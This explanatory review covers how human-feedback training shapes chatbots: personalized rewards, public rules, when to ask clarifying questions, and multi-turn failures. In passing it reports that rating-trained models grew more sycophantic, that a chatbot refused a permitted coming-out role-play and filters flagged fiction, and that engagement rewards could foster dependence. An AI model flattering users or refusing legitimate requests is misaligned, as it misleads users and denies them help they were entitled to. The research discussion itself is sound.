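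Both versions trained on ratings were also more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend, by about half a point on ten-point scales, and participants rewarded both traits. The study doesn't show that personal training made this worse than pooled training did. But when the reward is based on one person's ratings, ratings from people who dislike flattery don't offset it, so someone who enjoys flattery could get more and more of it.

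Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four versions in the same order as people had. But when they held their own conversations, they picked the participant's favourite 32% of the time, not much above the 25% expected by chance. People's ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. Tests on simulated raters, such as those of Gopinadh and colleagues, are therefore weak evidence that personal training will suit real individuals.

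### Written principles and user settings

Developers can ask the public what rules a chatbot should follow, then train it on those rules with a method such as Constitutional AI. A written rule can include the conditions that comparisons leave out, such as "unless the user asks", and people can debate it before training starts. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found only one attempt to write such rules with public participation, and it included only people in the United States.

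Public input still leaves the problem of combining preferences, because somebody has to decide what to do with a rule that most people support and a sizeable minority reject. People can also agree on a rule's wording while interpreting it differently. For example, nearly everyone might vote for "be truthful" but disagree about whether that means citing experts or challenging them.

Users could instead set the rules for their own conversations. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, built a system that asks a user a few questions and turns the answers into rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold." If its choices start to go wrong, it can ask again, but it accepts a new rule only if its past decisions would have been at least as good under that rule. On one set of household tasks, the system chose the user's preferred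 option 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a model given no information about the user. Showing the model examples of the user's past choices worked equally well on that set but much less well on two others. In a study with 30 people, the system also did better than the alternatives and required less effort from users than constant feedback.

These tasks had a fixed list of options, unlike a conversation, and the system assumes that preferences don't change. That assumption may be reasonable for general wishes, even though people's choices between individual replies are unstable. In *PRISM-X*, 92% of participants said that the instructions they had written two years earlier still reflected what they wanted.

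Explicit rules are also better for privacy, because users can see what the system has recorded and decide what to tell it. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated methods that rely on stated preferences or ratings at 74 out of 100 for acceptability, and methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or demographics at 53. They were least comfortable with the use of psychological traits and bodily signals. Personalized training needs a record of who preferred what, which is sensitive when the conversations are about religion, politics or emotional problems. Kirk and colleagues replaced PRISM participants' names with codes and checked the data for personal details, but acknowledge that some risk remains.

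### What should stay the same for everyone

A chatbot can reasonably adjust the length and tone of its advice to each tenant. But the legal deadline for returning a deposit doesn't depend on what the tenant wants to hear, and no tenant's preferences justify help with forging evidence against a landlord. One PRISM participant asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda. Training the chatbot on that person's ratings would teach it to give them worse medical information.

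PRISM therefore asks whether some feedback should not count, for example when people want things that would harm themselves or others. One proposal, which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe as "personalisation within bounds", would let people adapt a chatbot freely as long as it follows certain shared rules.

This seems right in principle, but people also disagree about the rules. Some PRISM participants wanted more protection from harmful content, while others reported that filters had flagged their fiction. One said a chatbot had refused to play a transphobic parent when they wanted to practise coming out. A shared rule against hateful language would have to allow that request, and neither a majority vote nor the user's own settings would be enough to decide where the exception should end.

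## Long conversations and unstated needs

People who ask a chatbot for advice often leave out facts that would change the answer. The chatbot can then guess those facts or ask for them. Ordinary RLHF favours guessing, because annotators judge the next reply and a question can only help the user later in the conversation. Asking can still lead to a better result, although every question takes the user's time and some are unnecessary.

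### Guess or ask?

Suppose a tenant types, "Write a letter to get my deposit back." The tenant may have heard nothing from the landlord and need a letter demanding the money, or may have received a list of deductions and need a letter disputing them. The chatbot can assume the first situation, which is more likely, and write the demand, or it can first ask which situation applies.

Suppose the right letter is worth 1 to the tenant, the wrong letter is worth 0, and answering a question subtracts 0.1. Half the tenants who get the wrong letter notice and have it corrected. They end up with 0.8, because reading the wrong letter and explaining the problem subtracts 0.2. The other half send the wrong letter and end up with 0. A wrong guess is therefore worth 0.4 on average once the task is finished.

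| Tenants who need the demand letter | Next reply only: guess | Next reply only: question | Finished task: guess | Finished task: question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Judged by the next reply, the guess always wins. Judged by the finished task, asking is better when 60% of tenants need the demand letter and worse when 90% do. If $p$ is the chance that the guess is right, $v$ the average value after a wrong guess and $c$ the cost of a question, asking is better when

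$$
c<(1-p)(1-v)
$$

A question is worth asking in the first row if the penalty for asking is less than 0.24, and in the second only if it is less than 0.06.

Optimisation makes the choice of reward matter more. Suppose 60% of tenants need the demand letter and the reference model asks a question before answering 20% of the time. With a beta of 0.25, the exact solution to the RLHF objective lowers this rate to about 2% if the reward covers only the next reply, but raises it to about 30% if the reward covers the finished task.

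Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that chatbots tend to assume one meaning of an ambiguous request because annotators can't easily tell what a clarifying question would lead to, and so may prefer a complete answer that presumes too much. Having annotators hold whole conversations doesn't remove the problem. Bai's annotators did this, but they still chose between two possible next replies at each step.

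### How often chatbots check

People in conversation check that they understand each other by asking what the other person meant, asking for more detail, or saying that they have understood. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) measured how often models do the same in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which one person supported, taught or persuaded another, and had GPT-3.5 write the expert's next message from the same history. Its messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human expert's to contain any of these checks. In the emotional support conversations, the human experts asked for clarification in 3% of their messages and asked a follow-up question in 28%. GPT-3.5 never asked for clarification and asked a follow-up question in 11% of its messages.

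To see where in training the gap arises, the researchers tuned a small Mistral model and tested it at ten points in each stage. Instruction tuning had no clear effect on whether the model checked at the same moments as the human supporters. During DPO, its timing matched theirs less well for all three kinds of check. The model also asked fewer follow-up questions after DPO, but it wrote more often that it had understood, so DPO mainly harmed the timing of its checks. A possible reason is that 13.8% of the preferred replies in the preference data contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. That data was synthetic, but models trained on human comparisons showed a similar decline.

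Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions didn't fix its timing either. It put follow-up questions in 42% of its messages, far more than the human supporters did, but still often asked them at different moments than the supporters.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) found that in logs of real use from WildChat and Bing Chat, assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns and gave more than the user had asked for in 45%. Users corrected the assistant in 18% of their turns. In another dataset, a person played the assistant and also asked for clarification in 2% of turns, but users made corrections in only 3%. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that how often an assistant asks matters less than whether it asks when it has misunderstood.

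Misunderstandings also came in clusters. In WildChat, the chance that a user's message tried to fix a misunderstanding was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% right after another such message. This may be because chatbots recover badly from mistakes, but a difficult request would produce the same pattern.

Models sometimes recognise that a request is ambiguous and answer it anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions, over half of them ambiguous. A question like "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because there are several film versions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified well over half of the ambiguous ones. When given the question itself, no model asked for clarification in more than about 5% of its replies. Many of the models also labelled clear questions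 as ambiguous, so a chatbot that asked for clarification whenever it suspected ambiguity would be tiresome.

Rewards based on live users' reactions may discourage questions too. Meta's chatbots asked half as many follow-up questions after being trained on users' heart reactions. Han and colleagues counted questions at the end of a reply, such as "How can I help you further?", many of which users would hardly miss. But in one example, a user was having a bad day and the original chatbot ended by asking what was on their mind. The heart model gave a higher score to a reply that dropped that question and offered a list of resources.

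### When the details arrive one at a time

If a chatbot doesn't ask, users have to supply the missing details as they notice the need for them. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested how well chatbots handle this by splitting 600 tasks into pieces and having a simulated user give 15 chatbots at most one piece per turn. Across six kinds of task, the chatbots scored 39% lower on average than when they received the whole task in one message. Listing the same pieces in one message lowered scores by only about 5%, so rewording the tasks as separate pieces explains little of the loss.

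The chatbots' reliability fell more than their ability. Across repeated runs of a task, a good run scored 16% lower than before, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The chatbots tended to offer a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep those assumptions after the user had supplied the facts. For instance, a chatbot might draft the tenant's demand letter, learn about the deductions, and then add a paragraph when it should start again.

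Users can partly work around this. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59 when the details arrived one at a time, 77 when a last message repeated them all, and 91 when it got the same list at the start of a new conversation. A tenant whose chat has gone wrong would probably do better to open a new one and put everything in the first message.

The simulated user revealed unrealistically little at a time, but in a smaller test with two models, performance fell even when the task was split into only two pieces. Laban and Hayashi expect real conversations to go worse than the simulated ones, which always ended with enough information to solve the task.

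Newer models still have the problem, though much less in programming. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted 414 of the same tasks and tested eight models. The models averaged 91.7% with the task in one message and 55.4% over several turns. The table shows two of the newer models.

| Task | GPT-5.6-Luna: one message, several turns | Claude Sonnet 5: one message, several turns |
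|---|---|---|
| Programming | 96%, 93% | 97%, 88% |
| School mathematics | 95%, 77% | 95%, 65% |
| Using software tools | 87%, 41% | 95%, 51% |
| Database queries | 94%, 43% | 94%, 42% |

Recent work on conversational coding may explain the better programming results. Something in the database test may have capped the scores, because five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% despite large differences in size and origin. Chen and colleagues also marked only the final reply, whereas Laban and Hayashi ended a conversation as soon as the chatbot gave a right answer.

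Further discussion lowered accuracy even when it left the task unchanged. When the simulated user asked two questions about a detail already given, average accuracy fell by another 4.4 points. When the user proposed a change and then withdrew it, accuracy was 8.1 points lower than without the proposal. In one case the user suggested raising a worker's pay from $0.80 to $0.90 per task and then rejected the idea, but GPT-5.6-Luna used $0.90 anyway. If exchanges that the chatbot starts have the same effect, a clarifying question lowers accuracy somewhat as well as taking the user's time.

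Tests that don't split up a single task usually find smaller losses. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second follow-up. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% to 68.6% over the same number of turns. The later requests may have been harder, and the judge in *ToolTurns* did not see all the earlier evidence. *TurnWise* (2026) is a fairer test because it compares a model's replies in a conversation with its own replies to single requests. GPT-5 Chat still did worse in conversation.

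A chatbot can remember a detail but fail to act on it. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) describes a test in which Grok 4.5 remembered that the user had a cat and knew that lilies are poisonous to cats, but recommended other flowers that are poisonous to them. A user shouldn't have to specify that the flowers must be safe for the cat.

All these tests used finished chatbots, so they can't show that judging single replies caused the losses. The Mistral experiment is more direct evidence, but only about when a model checks its understanding.

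### Rewarding what happens later

A developer can instead judge a reply by what follows it. Zhang and colleagues did this for questions with several possible answers by simulating users who each wanted a different one. If the model asked a clarifying question, every simulated user replied and the model answered each one. The clarifying question's score was the share of users who then got the answer they wanted. A direct answer's score was the share of users it satisfied immediately. Ties went to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions. They then used these scores to choose pairs of replies for DPO.

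A small Llama 3 model that always asked a question first scored 36.5 after this training, on a 100-point measure of how well the answers matched what users wanted. It scored 30.9 when a conventional reward model had chosen the better questions, and a version that always answered directly scored 24.8. Some of the gain may be artificial, since asking raised the score from 31.2 to 42.9 even on questions with only one meaning. The simulated users had seen the right answer, and although the researchers discarded replies that stated it, hints could have remained.

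Learning when to ask was harder. When a Llama 2 model could either ask a clarifying question or answer directly, its choices matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 52.1% for random choices.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied the idea to longer tasks. Their software takes a possible reply, simulates how the conversation might continue, and scores the whole conversation:

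$$
\mathrm{MR}(m)=\mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h,m,f)\big],\qquad R^*=S-\min(\lambda T,1)+J
$$

Here $m$ is the reply, $h$ the conversation so far and $f$ a simulated continuation. $S$ measures success at the user's task, $T$ is the number of tokens, $\lambda$ sets the penalty for length, and $J$ is an AI judge's score for how engaging the conversation is. A question can therefore be rewarded for the better letter it leads to. Simulating every conversation to its end would take too much computation, so the researchers simulated one to three turns ahead and found that two gave a good balance.

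CollabLLM is a small Llama 3.1 model trained this way. In tests with simulated users, its relative improvement over the best untrained version averaged 18.5% across writing, programming and mathematics. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%.

The test with real people is more persuasive. Wu and colleagues had 201 crowd workers write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original Llama model, the same model with instructions to ask questions, or CollabLLM. CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6%. It also reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original, or roughly three minutes of an average 28-minute session. Of its users, 57% gave their document one of the top ratings, compared with 39% of the original model's users. One user of the original complained, "The AI just agreed with me on pretty much everything."

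This is good evidence that rewarding later turns can improve a conversation for the user. However, the participants judged their own documents, had no personal need for them, and had to continue for at least eight turns. Someone who wants a quick answer may be less patient with questions.

### Needless questions and simulated people

CollabLLM sometimes asked unnecessary questions. In a test on questions about a text, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. At those rates, if one request in ten were ambiguous, CollabLLM would ask about 53 useful questions and 249 needless ones per 1,000 requests. Some participants in the writing study said it had asked for information they had already given. The version that relied only on instructions to ask questions was worse. Its users took longer than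 CollabLLM's, and one said it repeated the same questions "over and over".

Questions can also be intrusive. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues warn that a chatbot that keeps asking questions may lead people who want support to disclose more than they should. The tenant's chatbot needs information about the deductions, but probably not about why the tenant moved out.

Simulated users are likely to hide how much questions burden real people, because they keep answering. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on the same tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, too similar in style and rarely frustrated. As a result, AI agents succeeded more often and received more positive feedback with them than with people. A chatbot trained on such users could learn to treat questions as almost no burden.

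The choice of simulator also matters. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so training on them could serve those users worse. *SimulatorArena* (2025), however, found that simulators can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluation. Both findings can be right, since a simulator may rank two chatbots correctly and still underestimate how soon people lose patience.

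Real users would solve that problem but make it harder to tell which reply led to the result. In the deposit example, a right guess is worth 1 and asking is worth 0.9. When 60% of tenants need the demand letter, asking is better on average, but if a developer compares one conversation that began with a guess and one that began with a question, the guess scores higher 60% of the time. If the developer compares the averages of ten conversations of each kind, asking scores higher about 90% of the time. Software can rerun a simulated conversation ten times from the same point, but a real tenant has it only once, so developers would have to pool many similar conversations in which the tenants, landlords and later replies all differ.

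Newer methods avoid part of this difficulty by using a model's greater skill with single messages. One copy of the model is given the complete task in one message, while another receives it over a conversation, and training brings the second copy's final answer closer to what the first would write. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that this recovered 75–100% of the loss on mathematics tasks. Chen and colleagues adapted the method to cases where users change their minds and raised accuracy by an average of 10.8 points across four models. Their version needs no annotator or satisfaction score, but it trains only the final answer, so it teaches the model to use what the user has said but doesn't teach it to ask for what is missing.

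### After the conversation ends

Even a rating of the whole conversation comes before the tenant knows whether the advice worked. Wu and colleagues measured participants' satisfaction with a document they had just finished, and did not follow up on what happened to it.

A rating also can't show whether someone has become dependent on the chatbot. A tenant who gets help with every message to the landlord may be satisfied each time and still be unable to handle the next dispute alone. CollabLLM's reward includes a score for engagement, which could encourage dependence, although its penalty for length works against that.

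There is little longer-term evidence. The MIT Media Lab found only a correlation between heavy use and worse wellbeing, and Cheng's experiments measured only what people intended to do. *PRISM-X* went back to people after two years but asked about their preferences, not how they had fared. None of these studies shows whether training a chatbot on whole conversations leaves its users better off months later.

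Return visits are no substitute, and Han and colleagues found that such long-term signals can be much harder to predict from a chatbot's replies than hearts are. A direct test would randomly assign people to chatbots trained in different ways and contact them later. For tenants who asked about deposits, it would be enough to ask two months later whether they got the money back. If 50% of tenants recovered their deposit with one chatbot and 55% with the other, a study would need about 1,600 tenants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is large for an academic study but small for a company that already runs A/B tests on a million prompts. The study could also measure dependence by giving people a similar problem to solve without the chatbot.
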